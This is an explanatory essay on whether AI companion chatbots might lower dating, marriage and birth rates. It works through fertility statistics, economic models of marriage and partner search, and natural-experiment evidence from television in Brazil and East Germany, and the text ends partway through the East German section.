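# Could AI companions reduce dating, marriage and births?

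## The claim, and how partnering and births are measured

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or sexual talk. The term covers apps built for that purpose, such as Replika, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. AI intimacy means only romantic or sexual use of an AI system, not asking a chatbot for advice or company. Birth rates across the rich world had been falling for about fifteen years when these products became widely used. Some researchers, advocacy groups and commentators now expect AI intimacy to lower birth rates further by drawing people away from dating, and so from marriage and children.

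### What the proponents expect

Brad Wilcox, a sociologist and senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, says AI could destroy jobs for young adults while also producing "an online entertainment shock that drives in-person dating down even more". Marriage and fertility, he says, would then reach new lows. Daniel Hess, a pronatalist (someone who wants higher birth rates), quotes Wilcox in the institute's *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*. He also quotes Alice Evans, a social scientist at King's College London, who foresees a "double squeeze" on romance from lost earnings and digital distraction. On whether companion apps will take a significant share of young people out of the dating market, Hess says "Who knows?", but he finds it hard to imagine that the effect on births could be anything but negative.

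Wilcox and Evans describe two shocks, only one of which involves companions. If AI cuts young graduates' wages and they marry less as a result, that decline is not an effect of companions. Both shocks would affect the same age group in the same years, so their effects will be hard to tell apart.

Morell and Lawrence (2026) make a longer case in *The Impacts of Digital Technology on Human Relationships*, a report that the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published in May. They argue that a companion flatters its user and offers comfort without friction, so the user loses the wish to find a human partner and the skills to keep one. In their account, marriages then fall, and births fall too because most parents conceive within marriage. They write that companions "are replacing real-life relationships". Morell went a little further in an interview that The Washington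 Stand reported, describing a possible future in which people prefer a chatbot to dating, marrying and having children.

Morell and Lawrence say it is difficult to separate the effect of digital technology on falling fertility from other economic and cultural causes, and that "we can't quantify exactly how much" smartphones and social media have changed it. AI companions have a far shorter record than the iPhone, which has been on sale since 2007. Morell and Lawrence cite figures on how many people use AI companions and how the users feel, but going from those figures to an effect on marriage and births is an inference.

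Both organisations campaign for marriage. The Institute for Family Studies states in *Our Mission* that its purpose is to "strengthen marriage and family life", and it runs a Get Married Initiative and a Pronatalism Initiative. The Ethics and Public Policy Center describes its work as applying the Judeo-Christian moral tradition to public policy. In its press release for the May report, *Tech is Replacing Relationships and Crippling Marriage and Fertility Rates* (2026), the center calls for immediate action, including age limits on AI companions. This advocacy is a reason to read the underlying studies as well as the summaries of them, though it doesn't make the claim false.

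Academic demographers have so far given companions less attention. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, describes four ways AI might change who has children: jobs and pay, reproductive medicine, the matching algorithms of dating platforms, and the influence of personalised feeds on people's ideas about parenthood. She does not include companions. Several of these channels could also raise births, for example if AI improves fertility treatment or takes over housework.

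### The five links

The claim is really a chain, and it needs every one of these links to hold:

1. Many people use AI for intimacy.
2. That use makes them search less for a human partner.
3. Less searching leads to fewer unions, a union being a marriage or a couple living together.
4. Fewer unions lead to fewer births.
5. The change in births is large enough to detect.

Each link can hold only in part, and the effect shrinks at every step where that happens. A man who talks to a companion every night but never intended to date adds to the number of users without reducing the number of couples. A woman who stops using dating apps for a year may still meet someone at work. Some couples who never form would have had no children, and some people have children without a partner. A large number of users is therefore very weak evidence about births on its own, but much of the public argument goes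 straight from the first link to the fourth.

### How one year's births become a rate

The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if her chance of giving birth at each age matched the birth rate for women of that age in a single year. Statisticians add up the births per 1,000 women in each age group and multiply by the number of years a woman spends in each group. The latest official American figures, for 2025, are in *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026).

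| Age of mother | Births per 1,000 women, 2024 | Births per 1,000 women, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| 20–24 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| 25–29 | 89.5 | 85.6 |
| 30–34 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| 35–39 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| 40–44 | 12.7 | 12.8 |

Including the very small rates for girls under 15 and women over 44, the 2025 column adds up to 314.8. Multiplying by five and dividing by 1,000 gives a TFR of about 1.57 children per woman, down from 1.60 the year before. A population needs a TFR of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration.

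The two columns also show rates falling among women under 30 and rising among women in their thirties. This pattern is consistent with women postponing births or marriages rather than forgoing them. It doesn't prove postponement, because the women in their early thirties in 2025 are a different group from those in their early twenties that year. Nobody will know for another decade or so how many of the younger group will marry or have children later.

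Postponement lowers the yearly rate even when nobody ends up with fewer children. Suppose 1,000 women in a country reach each age every year, and each has one child at 28 and another at 30. There are 2,000 births a year and the TFR is 2.0. From 2030, one in ten of the women turning 28 each year delays both births by two years, to 30 and 32, so every woman still has two children. In 2030 the 28-year-olds have 900 babies instead of 1,000, while the 30-year-olds, who began on the old schedule, still have 1,000. The TFR drops to 1.9 and stays there for four years. It returns to 2.0 in 2034, when the first women who delayed turn 32 and have their second children.

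The recovery share is the fraction of births missed at younger ages that the same people have later. In the example it is 100%. If the delayers in each year's group later had only 150 of their 200 postponed children, the recovery share would be 75%, and lifetime fertility would settle at 1.95. Real recovery shares can fall below 100%. Mbah's *Decline in marriage and relationships among factors driving global fertility slump* reports a 2026 review led by the demographer Tomáš Sobotka, who notes that fertility declines with age and assisted reproduction cannot fully make up for years of delay.

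If people spend ages 24 to 26 with AI companions instead of dating, then date, marry and have two children later than they otherwise would have, yearly marriage and birth figures will dip as the habit spreads and recover afterwards. Someone looking only at the dip could mistake this delay for a permanent loss.

### The trend before AI companions

Most of the recent fall in births came before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, median fertility had been stable for roughly two decades when it stood at 1.71 children per woman in 2007. Sixteen years later it was down to 1.44. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026), the source of these figures, attributes much of the decline to smartphones. By 2023, Israel was the only member above replacement, and South Korea's rate was down to 0.72. The American rate fell from 2.12 to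 1.62 over the same period, more steeply than the median.

In 2025 American women had 3,606,400 babies, 1% fewer than in 2024. That comes to 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, 23% below the 2007 rate. Hamilton and colleagues report that the rate at ages 15 to 19 fell from 41.5 per 1,000 in 2007 to 11.7 in 2025. That drop alone lowered the total fertility rate by about 0.15 births per woman, a little over a quarter of the whole American decline since 2007. A fall in marriage was probably not the main reason that births among 16-year-olds declined.

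The marriage figures are less uniform than the proponents' account suggests. Morell and Lawrence use the crude marriage rate, the number of marriages per 1,000 people of all ages, which fell from 9.8 in 1990 to 6.1 in 2023. But that population includes children and people who are already married, so demographers often prefer the refined rate, the number of marriages per 1,000 unmarried women. Bowling Green State University's *Fast Facts on American Marriages* puts the refined rate at 31.2 in 2024, when there were about 2.4 million new marriages. The rate was at the same level in 2011 and was stable in between.

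The stable total seems to conceal a shift toward later marriage. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite figures showing that first-marriage rates fell by roughly 45% among people aged 18 to 29 between 1990 and 2019, but more than doubled among people in their fifties, whose marriages rarely lead to births. The median age at first marriage in 2025 was 30.8 for men and 28.4 for women, up from 23.5 and 21.1 fifty years earlier, according to Census Bureau estimates reported by Gettysburg Connection.

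Marriage figures leave out unmarried couples who live together, so the share of adults with no partner at home is a better measure for this claim. That share rose for about twenty years and then fell. Pew Research Center's *Share of U.S. adults living without a romantic partner has ticked down* puts it at 44% in 2019 and 42% in 2023, with a decline in every age group. At ages 25 to 34, the ages that matter most for births, 43% of women and 34% of men lived with a spouse in 2022, and about 17% of each lived with an unmarried partner, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Living Arrangements Varied Across Age Groups* (2024).

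Morell and Lawrence report a larger decline, with the share of 18- to 29-year-olds living with a partner falling from 42% in 2014 to 32% in 2024. Their figures come from the General Social Survey, which is far smaller than the Census Bureau's surveys, and they cover a longer period and a younger group, so both findings could be right. Still, the Census data show that the long decline in partnering had levelled off or slightly reversed just before AI companions arrived, while births kept falling.

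### Fewer couples, or fewer children per couple

Births can fall because fewer people form couples (the partnering margin) or because couples have fewer children (the within-couple margin). AI companions would mainly affect partnering, though a husband's heavy use of a chatbot might also affect how many children a couple has. It therefore helps to know which margin has been driving births down, but the best-known estimates seem to contradict each other.

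For the United States, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo look at adults aged 25 to 44 between 2003 and 2024. The married share fell from 64% to 54%, and the average number of children in a married adult's household fell from 1.66 to 1.55. They attribute 70% of the fall in children per adult to the decline in marriage and 30% to married people having fewer children. A rough calculation gives a similar split. The 10-point fall in the married share, at about 1.6 children per married adult, lowers the average by 0.16 children per adult. The drop of 0.11 children per married adult, with about 59% of adults married on average over the period, lowers it by another 0.065.

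In Finland the weights are reversed. The TFR there fell from 1.87 in 2010 to 1.35 in 2019, and first births made up three-quarters of the decline. Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä (2022), in *Less Partnering, Less Children, or Both?*, used national population registers to follow childless men and women aged 15 to 45. For each age and year they calculated the probability that a single person moves in with someone, that a cohabiting couple marries or separates, and that a person in each situation has a first child. They then recalculated the years after 2010 using different sets of probabilities. If all the probabilities had stayed at their 2010 values, 78.6% of women would eventually have had a child, compared with 68.1% under the actual probabilities. They changed one set of probabilities at a time to measure how much each contributed to the gap. Lower first-birth rates accounted for 76% of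 it, less union formation for 21% and more separations for 6%. (The shares need not add up to exactly 100%.) Nearly all of the union-formation part came from fewer cohabiting couples marrying; fewer people moving in together explained only 2%.

Changes in partnering seem to account for 70% of the American fall, and changes within unions for about 75% of the Finnish one. The countries may well differ, but the two calculations also measure different things. The American one counts children living in the household, including those born many years earlier, while the Finnish one counts first births. The American one also divides people by marriage, so it groups unmarried couples who live together with people who have no partner. Over the period, the married share of Americans fell by ten points, while the share with no partner rose by six, from 29% to 35%. The remaining four points or so are couples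 who live together unmarried. Partnering would therefore account for less than 70% of the American fall if the calculation counted all unions instead of only marriages.

The Finnish figure needs a similar caution, but in the opposite direction. Of its 76%, 55 points come from women who were already living with a partner or husband. Another 17 points come from women who were single at the end of one year and had both a baby and a live-in partner by the end of the next, and 4 points come from single mothers. Hellstrand and colleagues also point out that the decline in births may have caused some of the decline in marriage, because couples who don't want children have less reason to marry. Young people also started to become less likely to move in with a partner toward the end of the study period. For 25-year-old men, the yearly probability fell from 14% in 2015 to 12% in 2018.

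The Finnish case shows that births can fall very fast while people keep moving in together at almost the old rate. A future drop in births alone would therefore not indicate that fewer couples are forming, let alone that chatbots are the cause.

### Two senses of "measurable"

People who ask whether AI companions will have a measurable effect on births may mean either of two things. One is whether national statistics would show a change in the trend. Births, at least, are counted thoroughly enough for this, since the American figures for 2025 are based on 99.95% of all birth records. But an effect of companions would have to be distinguished from changes that happen anyway. American births fell by an average of 2% a year from 2015 to 2020 and have fluctuated since, for reasons that demographers still dispute.

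The other question is whether a study could identify the effect, meaning separate it from everything else that was going on. A change can be visible and still have no identified cause. Morell and Lawrence observe that American fertility dropped steeply around 1960, just after television had reached 90% of homes. As they acknowledge, contraception was spreading too, and the dates alone can't separate their effects. Conversely, a careful comparison of a few hundred towns can detect an effect too small to notice in the national rate.

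Comparing users with non-users is not enough to show whether AI companions reduce dating, marriage or births. If a survey finds that people with AI companions marry less often than people without them, the users may have been lonelier, shyer or less interested in marriage before they opened the app. An existing difference that can be mistaken for an effect of use is called selection, and it is a concern in almost every survey in this field.

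To get around selection, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that gives some people a technology and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a court blocked a companion app in one province over a tax dispute, and marriages there then diverged from those in the province next door, the app would be a plausible cause. A related method uses an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts access to the technology and is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use terrain, because hills make mobile networks harder to build and rugged American counties tended to get fast mobile internet later. They compare births and marriages in more and less rugged counties. If rugged counties also had worse job markets or more opioid deaths, the effects of those problems could be mistaken for effects of mobile internet, so the researchers control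 for opioids, geography and education.

AI companions offer less of this kind of variation than earlier technologies did. Television and broadband spread from place to place over years, as companies put up transmitters and laid cable. A companion app is available to almost everyone with a phone the day it is released.

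## When a substitute for a partner reduces partnering

In economics, two goods are substitutes if people want less of one when the other gets cheaper or better, and complements if they want more. The claim's second and third links, that AI intimacy reduces searching and that less searching leads to fewer unions, assume that a companion is a substitute for a partner. But a partner provides many things, and a technology may compete with only some of them. For example, *Does Television Kill Your Sex Life?* (Lucas and Wilson, 2018) treats television as a possible substitute for sex as leisure, but not for sex as a way to have children.

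### Becker's theory of marriage

The usual starting point is a theory by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, describes a household as a kind of small factory. Its members combine their own time with things they buy to produce what they really want, which includes meals, children, prestige, recreation, companionship, love and health. By marriage he means only that two people share a household, so the theory also covers unmarried couples who live together. They do so if both expect to be better off than they would be alone. If they can divide what they produce as they like, this comes down to one condition:

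*output together ≥ his output alone + her output alone*

The difference between the two sides is the joint gain. It exists because a man's time and a woman's time are not perfect substitutes for each other, or for anything they could buy. Becker illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula in which the inputs multiply: *Z = k · xᵃ · t₁ᵇ · t₂ᶜ*, where *Z* is household output, *x* is bought goods, and *t₁* and *t₂* are the two people's hours at home. If either person's hours are zero, so is output, however much the other buys. Real single people do produce something at home, but less than they would with a partner's help.

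Suppose a man and a woman would each have 40 units of well-being a year alone, and 100 between them as a couple, a joint gain of 20. If a companion app gives the man 10 units a year, but only while he is single, the joint gain falls to 10. The two still marry, but he now needs at least 50 of the 100 units, rather than 40, to prefer marriage. If the app gives him 25 units, they would have 105 between them while single, so they are better off not marrying. A companion can therefore change the terms of a relationship without preventing it, and the relationships it does prevent are those with little joint gain.

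If the man would go on using the app after the wedding and enjoy it just as much, both sides of the condition rise by the same amount and his decision stays the same. The effect on marriage depends on how much more the technology is worth to single people than to couples. Greenwood and Guner (2004), in *Marriage and Divorce since World War II*, apply this reasoning to washing machines, frozen food and other goods that save housework. In their model, single people devote a larger share of their spending to such goods, so they gain more when prices fall. They then become pickier about whom they marry, and divorce becomes more attractive to married people. The share of American women aged 18 to 64 who were married, leaving out widows, fell from 82% in 1950 to 62% in 2000, and the model can reproduce a substantial part of this decline.

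That result depends on the assumption that the benefit of additional home-produced goods falls faster than that of other goods. Greenwood and Guner show that without this assumption, cheaper appliances don't change the relative appeal of marriage. AI products probably also differ in how they affect that appeal. A romantic chatbot seems likely to be worth more to single people than to spouses. An assistant that plans meals and fills in tax forms might be worth at least as much to a family as to a single person.

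### What a partner supplies

*The gains from marriage* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) describes five material gains from living together: sharing things that both partners can use at once, such as a home; dividing up paid work and housework; supporting each other through study; covering for each other in illness or unemployment; and coordinating childcare. It cites an estimate from Canadian data that a couple who separated would have to spend 41% more to keep consuming the same things. The estimate leaves out housing, one of the easiest things to share, so the full figure is probably higher.

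A chatbot competes mainly with the emotional benefits of having a partner, and with some of the sexual ones, but it doesn't lower a person's rent the way living with a partner can.

| What a partner supplies | What a chatbot can supply now | What better voice, memory or robots might change |
|---|---|---|
| Company and affection | Much of the conversation and reassurance, but no physical presence | A natural voice and a long memory could make it more convincing |
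| Sex | Sexual talk and fantasy | Robots might add physical contact |
| Shared income and living costs | Nothing | Little; a robot would be another expense |
| Housework | Planning and advice | Robots could do much of it, for couples as well as single people |
| Insurance against bad luck | Comfort and advice, but no second wage | Robots might help to nurse a sick owner |
| Children | Nothing | Help with childcare, but no second parent |
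| Social standing | Little | Depends on what other people come to accept |

The last column is conjecture. The middle column is largely consistent with Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's argument that digital goods can replace stimulation, background company and the feeling that somebody approves of you, but not practical cooperation, physical attachment, risk sharing or the possibility of having children. Fifty years earlier, Becker similarly noted that people can buy sex, cleaning and meals, but not children of their own.

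Even in the first row, a chatbot provides something different from a partner. Researcher Brian Willoughby told Deseret News (2025) that companions lack "reciprocal commitment", the knowledge that the other person could leave and has chosen to stay. They also tend to agree with everything. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion company Nomi.AI, calls this the hardest problem in the business, though one user interviewed there says her AI husband "isn't afraid to tell me no". Companies are working on companions that push back more, but it is hard to say whether that would make them better substitutes, since some users may like them because they don't argue.

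### Why replacing one part may not be enough

Someone deciding whether to look for a partner compares the whole relationship with the whole alternative. Suppose a relationship is worth 100 units to a woman, 30 of them for company, and the drawbacks of finding and living with a partner (effort, compromise and lost freedom) amount to 60. If an AI companion provides 20 of the 30 units, a relationship would still add 80, which is more than 60, so she would still look for a partner. If the drawbacks amounted to 85, she would look for a partner without the companion but not with it. The effect on the number of couples therefore depends on how many people are close to indifferent between having a partner and not having one.

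An AI companion can even make an imperfect partner more acceptable. A man who wants to talk about chess every evening could marry a woman who has no interest in the game and discuss it with a chatbot instead.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the other things a partner provides offer much protection against substitution, though, and the first is historical. Greenwood and Guner describe a shift "from economics to romance", in which mutual attraction became a more important reason to marry as machines and shops took over household work. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, a book chapter that argues companions cannot fulfil the function of marriage, cites the historian Stephanie Coontz's view that marriage for love is barely two centuries old. If company and affection now matter more in the decision to marry, a technology that imitates them competes with the main remaining reason to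 marry, apart from children.

The other reason is that the parts of the bundle arrive at different times. People usually go on a first date for company, attraction or sex, and the shared rent and children come years later. A 24-year-old who gets enough company from an app may never meet the person with whom he would have wanted children at 30, even if he hasn't decided against a family. The bundle argument therefore works better for people who plan ahead than for those who drift into relationships.

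### A search model with numbers

Becker's condition describes two people who have already met. Most single people are in a different position, since they have to decide whether to accept the person in front of them or wait for someone better. In the second part of *A Theory of Marriage*, Becker has people search until any improvement they can expect is no longer worth the time and effort. Burdett and Coles, in *Long-Term Partnership Formation*, set out the standard version, in which the best strategy is to accept the first candidate above a fixed cut-off. This cut-off is the reservation value, the lowest quality of partner a person would accept instead of staying single. It satisfies

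*R = b + (α / r) × (average of x − R, counting candidates below R as zero)*

Here *R* is the reservation value, *b* is the value of a year of single life, *α* is the number of willing candidates a person meets per year, *r* is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and *x* is the yearly value of life with a given candidate. The cut-off equals the current value of single life plus the value of being able to keep looking. A companion could raise *b* by making single life more pleasant. It could also lower *α* by taking up evenings when its user would otherwise have met people. This is a form of displacement, which means taking up time that would otherwise have gone to other people.

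Suppose someone meets one candidate a year, with match values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and accepts anyone above a reservation value of 60. They have a 40% chance of finding a partner each year, so the chance of still being single after five years is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The table compares this with the results for an AI companion that raises the reservation value to 65, and for one that keeps it at 60 but reduces meetings to 0.8 a year.

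| | Chance of a match each year | Still single after 5 years | Still single after 10 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No companion | 40% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 2.5 years |
| Reservation value rises to 65 | 35% | 11.6% | 1.3% | 2.9 years |
| Meetings fall to 0.8 a year | 32% | 14.5% | 2.1% | 3.1 years |

With a discount rate of 20% a year, chosen for illustration, a person whose cut-off is 60 values single life at 20. To raise the cut-off to 65, a companion would have to raise that value to about 34. The cut-off rises only about a third as much as the value of single life because much of the reason for waiting is the hope of meeting someone better, and a fussier person will wait longer for that. For people who discount the future less, the companion would have to raise the value of single life even more to have the same effect.

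The formula also gives a smaller effect in the second case, because a person who meets fewer candidates has less to gain from waiting and should become less choosy. With the same numbers, the cut-off falls from 60 to 57, and 12.1% are still single after five years instead of 14.5%. People may not really adjust like this, particularly if they don't notice that they are meeting fewer people.

Some evidence suggests that people search in roughly this way. Holding out for a good partner is more worthwhile when potential partners differ more. In *Waiting for Mr. Right*, Gould and Paserman find that women search longer for a husband in American cities where men's wages are more unequal, and they attribute about 25% of the decline in marriage over several decades to rising inequality. Economists have also adapted the framework to technology. In *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (2026), Ershov,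 Fong and Yildirim present a model of dating apps in which easier search draws more people in but lowers each participant's chance of a match. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) makes leisure central to the decision to marry.

### Delay, and when it becomes permanent

In the table, a higher reservation value mostly delays partnering. It adds 3.8 percentage points to the share still single after five years, but only 0.7 points after ten. Nearly everyone eventually finds a partner, on average a few months later, and choosier people end up with better matches (a mean of 82.5 instead of 80). If the real world worked like this, companions would mostly postpone unions and births.

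The most important simplification behind this comforting result is that the other person always says yes. Suppose instead that each candidate also accepts only 40% of the people they meet, and that the two judgements are independent. The yearly chance of a match is then 40% of 40%, or 16%, so 41.8% are still single after five years and 17.5% after ten. If men's cut-off rises to 65 and women's stays at 60, the yearly chance falls to 14%, and 22.1% are single after ten years. If both rise to 65, 27.1% are single after ten years, almost ten points more than when both are 60. That gap was less than one point when the other person always said yes.

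A rate of 16% is also more realistic. *Accounting for Age in Marital Search Decisions* (Akin, Butler and Platt, 2012) used American census data from 2010 to estimate how many single people marry at each age. The rate was about 16% a year for people without a college degree. For graduates it was much lower in the early twenties, reached 22% by age 30 and then fell gradually to about 17%. Even these rates are too high for single people as a whole, because they are based only on people who eventually married.

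Akin and colleagues find that opportunities to marry become less frequent as people get older, and that this is a main reason people lower their standards. For women, a decline in the value of single life also contributes. An AI companion that kept single life pleasant through a person's thirties would weaken one of the pressures to settle just as offers were becoming scarce. Some people who delayed could then stay single permanently, and others could find a partner too late to have the children they wanted.

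The example also assumes that people know a candidate's value on sight. Antler, Bird and Fershtman's *Learning in the Marriage Market* instead models dating as a process in which two people gradually learn how well they suit each other. A companion might end that process early, because a couple's first serious quarrel looks worse beside a partner who never quarrels. The example also leaves out divorce and assumes that everyone is searching from the start, but Becker separates the age at which a person enters the marriage market from the length of the search. Someone who spends three years with a chatbot before going on a first date has delayed entering the market by three years, even if the companion has no effect on the search afterwards.

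### How one person's withdrawal affects others

When someone stops looking for a partner, the person they would have married can still marry someone else. Imagine 100 men and 100 women who would have formed 100 couples, and suppose that 10 of the men and 5 of the women withdraw because of AI companions. If as many of the others as possible still pair up, the 90 remaining men form couples with 90 of the 95 remaining women. There are then ten fewer couples, and five women who never used a companion stay single.

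If nobody rematches, a couple survives only when neither partner withdraws. If withdrawals are random, an average of 85.5 of the 100 couples survive (90% of 95%), so 14.5 are lost. Rematching would reduce that loss by 4.5 couples, because the men whose partners withdrew could match with women whose partners withdrew. Real markets presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how easily those left behind meet and how well they suit each other.

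When rematching is easy, the number of couples depends on whichever sex withdraws more. If 10 out of 100 men withdrew, there would be 90 couples whether 5 or 10 out of 100 women withdrew. A survey showing that many women have taken up companions would therefore be a poor guide to the number of lost couples if even more men already had. Withdrawal by one sex also leaves the other with fewer options, which makes people less selective, according to Burdett and Coles's theory. Some of the lost couples would then form after all, though perhaps as worse matches.

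A fall in marriages could mean that people want partners less, meet fewer of them, or face a shortage of suitable ones, and it is hard to tell which from statistics on who marries whom. *Force of Attraction and Partner Availability in the U.S. Marriage Market* (Cheng, Dagsvik and colleagues, 2026) uses census samples from 2010 and 2019 to separate preferences for different kinds of partner from the supply of partners. *Communication Technology Advances and Consequences* (Moriya, 2025) compares Americans who left high school in 1972 with a group first surveyed in 1997. The later group found it easier to meet partners, but changed preferences affected marriage and cohabitation more than communication technology did.

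This finding doesn't rule out technology as a cause. Moriya measures the value of a relationship relative to single life, which he sets at zero. Anything that made single life more enjoyable, such as better entertainment at home or an AI companion, would appear in the results as a weaker preference for partners.

### AI as a complement

AI might also help people find partners and keep them. A shy man could practise conversation with a chatbot until he felt confident enough to ask someone out. People already use AI to improve a dating profile or think through a message, and some companion users say that practice helped them with real people. Suppose practice raises the share of women who would accept a particular man from 40% to 50%. In the version of the search model with mutual consent, his yearly chance of a match then rises from 16% to 20%, and his chance of still being single after five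 years falls from 41.8% to 32.8%.

Both effects can occur in the same person. If the companion makes this man choosier, raising his cut-off from 60 to 65, the share of women who would accept him has to rise from 40% to about 46% to offset this. Optimists and pessimists about companions disagree partly about which of these two numbers will change more. Morell and Lawrence expect companions to make users choosier and also reduce the share of people who would accept them. Social skills could suffer if a companion rewards behaviour that a real date would find tiresome, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may give users little practice at handling disagreement.

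AI is also becoming part of how people date and marry. Tinder has a feature that asks users interactive questions to improve their matches, according to Axios' *AI love, actually* (2025). The same article reports a survey by the wedding company The Knot in which 36% of people were using AI to plan their weddings, up from 20% a year earlier. These couples had already decided to marry, so the figure isn't evidence that AI leads to marriages. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) analyses the possibility that AI copies of people's personalities could search for matches on their behalf, considering far more candidates than any person could.

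Helping individuals find dates doesn't necessarily produce more couples. If a better profile wins a man a date with a woman who would otherwise have gone out with his neighbour, he gains at his neighbour's expense. Practice and advice increase the number of couples only when they lead to matches that wouldn't have happened otherwise, as they might for people who never dared to approach anyone.

AI could also keep existing couples together, for instance by helping them calm down and explain themselves after an argument. The effect on births might be small, since separations explained little of the decline in first births in Finland. AI advice can also help people separate, and a divorce lawyer told Axios that young clients use ChatGPT as a "divorce coach".

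### Telling a substitute from a complement

The clearest test would be to recruit several thousand single people who hope to find a partner, give a random half of them free access to a good AI companion for a year, and count the dates and relationships in both halves. The companion would be a substitute for those people if the group with access formed fewer relationships, and a complement if it formed more. Researchers would need to follow both groups for several more years to learn whether any drop in relationships was permanent or only a delay.

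Details of how users date would help to show why companions affect partnering. If companions raise users' reservation value, the minimum they will accept in a partner, users should go on about as many first dates as before but turn down more people, and the couples who do form should be better matched. If companions take up time that users would have spent dating, users should go on fewer first dates. If practising with companions makes users better at dating, more of the people they meet should want to see them again.

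An outage, a ban or a large price rise could serve as a natural experiment. If AI companions substitute for dating, users who lose access should date more than similar users who keep it, and if companions complement dating, they should date less. The average may hide opposite effects, since the same app could encourage a man who was too frightened to date and distract one who was about to start. Only the net effect matters for national birth rates, and it could be close to zero even if companions changed many individual lives.

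## Television

Researchers have studied television longer than any other technology that might compete with family life. It spread unevenly from place to place, which created several natural experiments.

Watching television could lower births in two ways. Through a content effect, what people see may change the life they want, for instance if the characters they admire have one child or none. Through a time-use effect, a form of displacement, viewing takes up hours that people might have spent with a spouse or out meeting someone, whatever is on. The time-use effect is closer to what most people fear from AI companions.

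DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, put the time-use part into a formula. When a media activity becomes more attractive, an outcome such as births changes in proportion to

*s × (a − ā)*

Here *s* is the share of time a person spends on the activity, *a* is the effect of an hour of it on the outcome, and *ā* is the average effect of an hour across everything the person does. Whether the outcome rises or falls therefore depends on what the activity replaces. Violent films, for example, seem to reduce crime in the short run, perhaps because some of the audience would otherwise have been getting drunk in a bar.

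### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it was illegal even to advertise contraceptives. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television set rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991. Most Brazilians, rich and poor, watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, made by the network Rede Globo.

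Families in the novelas were much smaller than those of the viewers. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) examined whether this affected births. They coded 115 novelas shown between 1965 and 1999 and found that 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children, while 21% had one. The families may have been small partly because a plot about four or five families is hard to manage if each of them is large.

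The researchers used Globo's expansion as a natural experiment. Its signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments granted broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had no obvious connection with local birth rates. But the order wasn't random, because Globo reached more developed areas first, and women there already had fewer children. The researchers therefore compared the change in births within each area when the signal arrived with the change over the same years in areas without it. This comparison controls for permanent differences between areas and for the national decline in births.

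The main remaining concern is that Globo may have arrived in places where births were about to fall anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues checked for this in several ways in the 2008 draft of their paper. Births did not start to fall in the ten years before the signal arrived, but dropped soon afterwards. Neither an area's future coverage nor coverage in neighbouring areas predicted its current fertility.

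Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, which is about the same as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling for women. These figures appear in *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a post about the paper on the economics blog Conversable Economist. The post also attributes about 7% of the whole fertility decline to television. A rough calculation gives a similar share. Half a percentage point a year over 35 childbearing years comes to about 0.18 children per woman, or about 6% of the 2.9 fall in the total fertility rate between 1970 and 1991. Many homes in covered areas had no television, so the effect on women who actually watched was probably larger.

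For AI companions, Globo's effect by age matters more than its average effect. In the 2008 draft, Globo had no detectable effect on women aged 15 to 24, but it lowered the chance of a birth by 8% at ages 25 to 34 and by 11% at ages 35 to 44. In the published version, the effect is also strongest in the middle and later childbearing years. Brazilian women were starting families at the same age as before but stopped having children sooner. The average woman had one child by age 24 in both 1970 and 1991, but the average for women in their early thirties fell from 4.4 children to 3.2.

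If television had mainly kept people from finding partners, the effect should have appeared among the youngest women. The estimates also control for whether a woman was married, so they would largely exclude any births lost because fewer women married.

### Stories or viewing hours?

Globo's arrival brought both new stories and a new way to spend the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two, starting with baby names. In a sample of 366 areas, they checked whether the twenty most popular names for children born in a given year, usually 1994, included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. They found a match in 33% of areas with Globo and 8.5% of areas without it. Parents were evidently paying attention to the characters, but choosing a child's name is a much smaller decision than choosing whether to have a child.

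A more direct test used SBT, Brazil's second-largest network, which relied on programmes imported from Mexico and the United States. If viewing hours themselves lowered births, SBT's arrival should have lowered them too. The researchers found no significant effect, even in areas that didn't receive Globo. This suggests that the content of Globo's programmes mattered more than viewing hours, but the evidence isn't decisive. SBT had a far smaller audience, so it presumably displaced less time, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

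Births also fell more in years after a novela in which the heroine rose in society, and among women within about four years of a leading character's age. Viewing hours alone would probably not produce that pattern. The draft still calls this evidence "only suggestive", because the data cannot separate the effect of Globo's programmes from that of its arrival. La Ferrara (2015) notes in a later review, *Mass Media and Social Change*, that the fall in births is compatible with both role models and time use. The Brazilian evidence supports an effect of content more than one of viewing time, mainly because the fall in births varied with the year's plots and the women's ages.

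### Western television in East Germany

More than 80% of East German households had a television by 1975, so the question there was mostly which programmes people watched. West German transmitters along the border and in West Berlin reached most of East Germany. Distance and terrain kept the signal from the area around Dresden and from part of the north-east.

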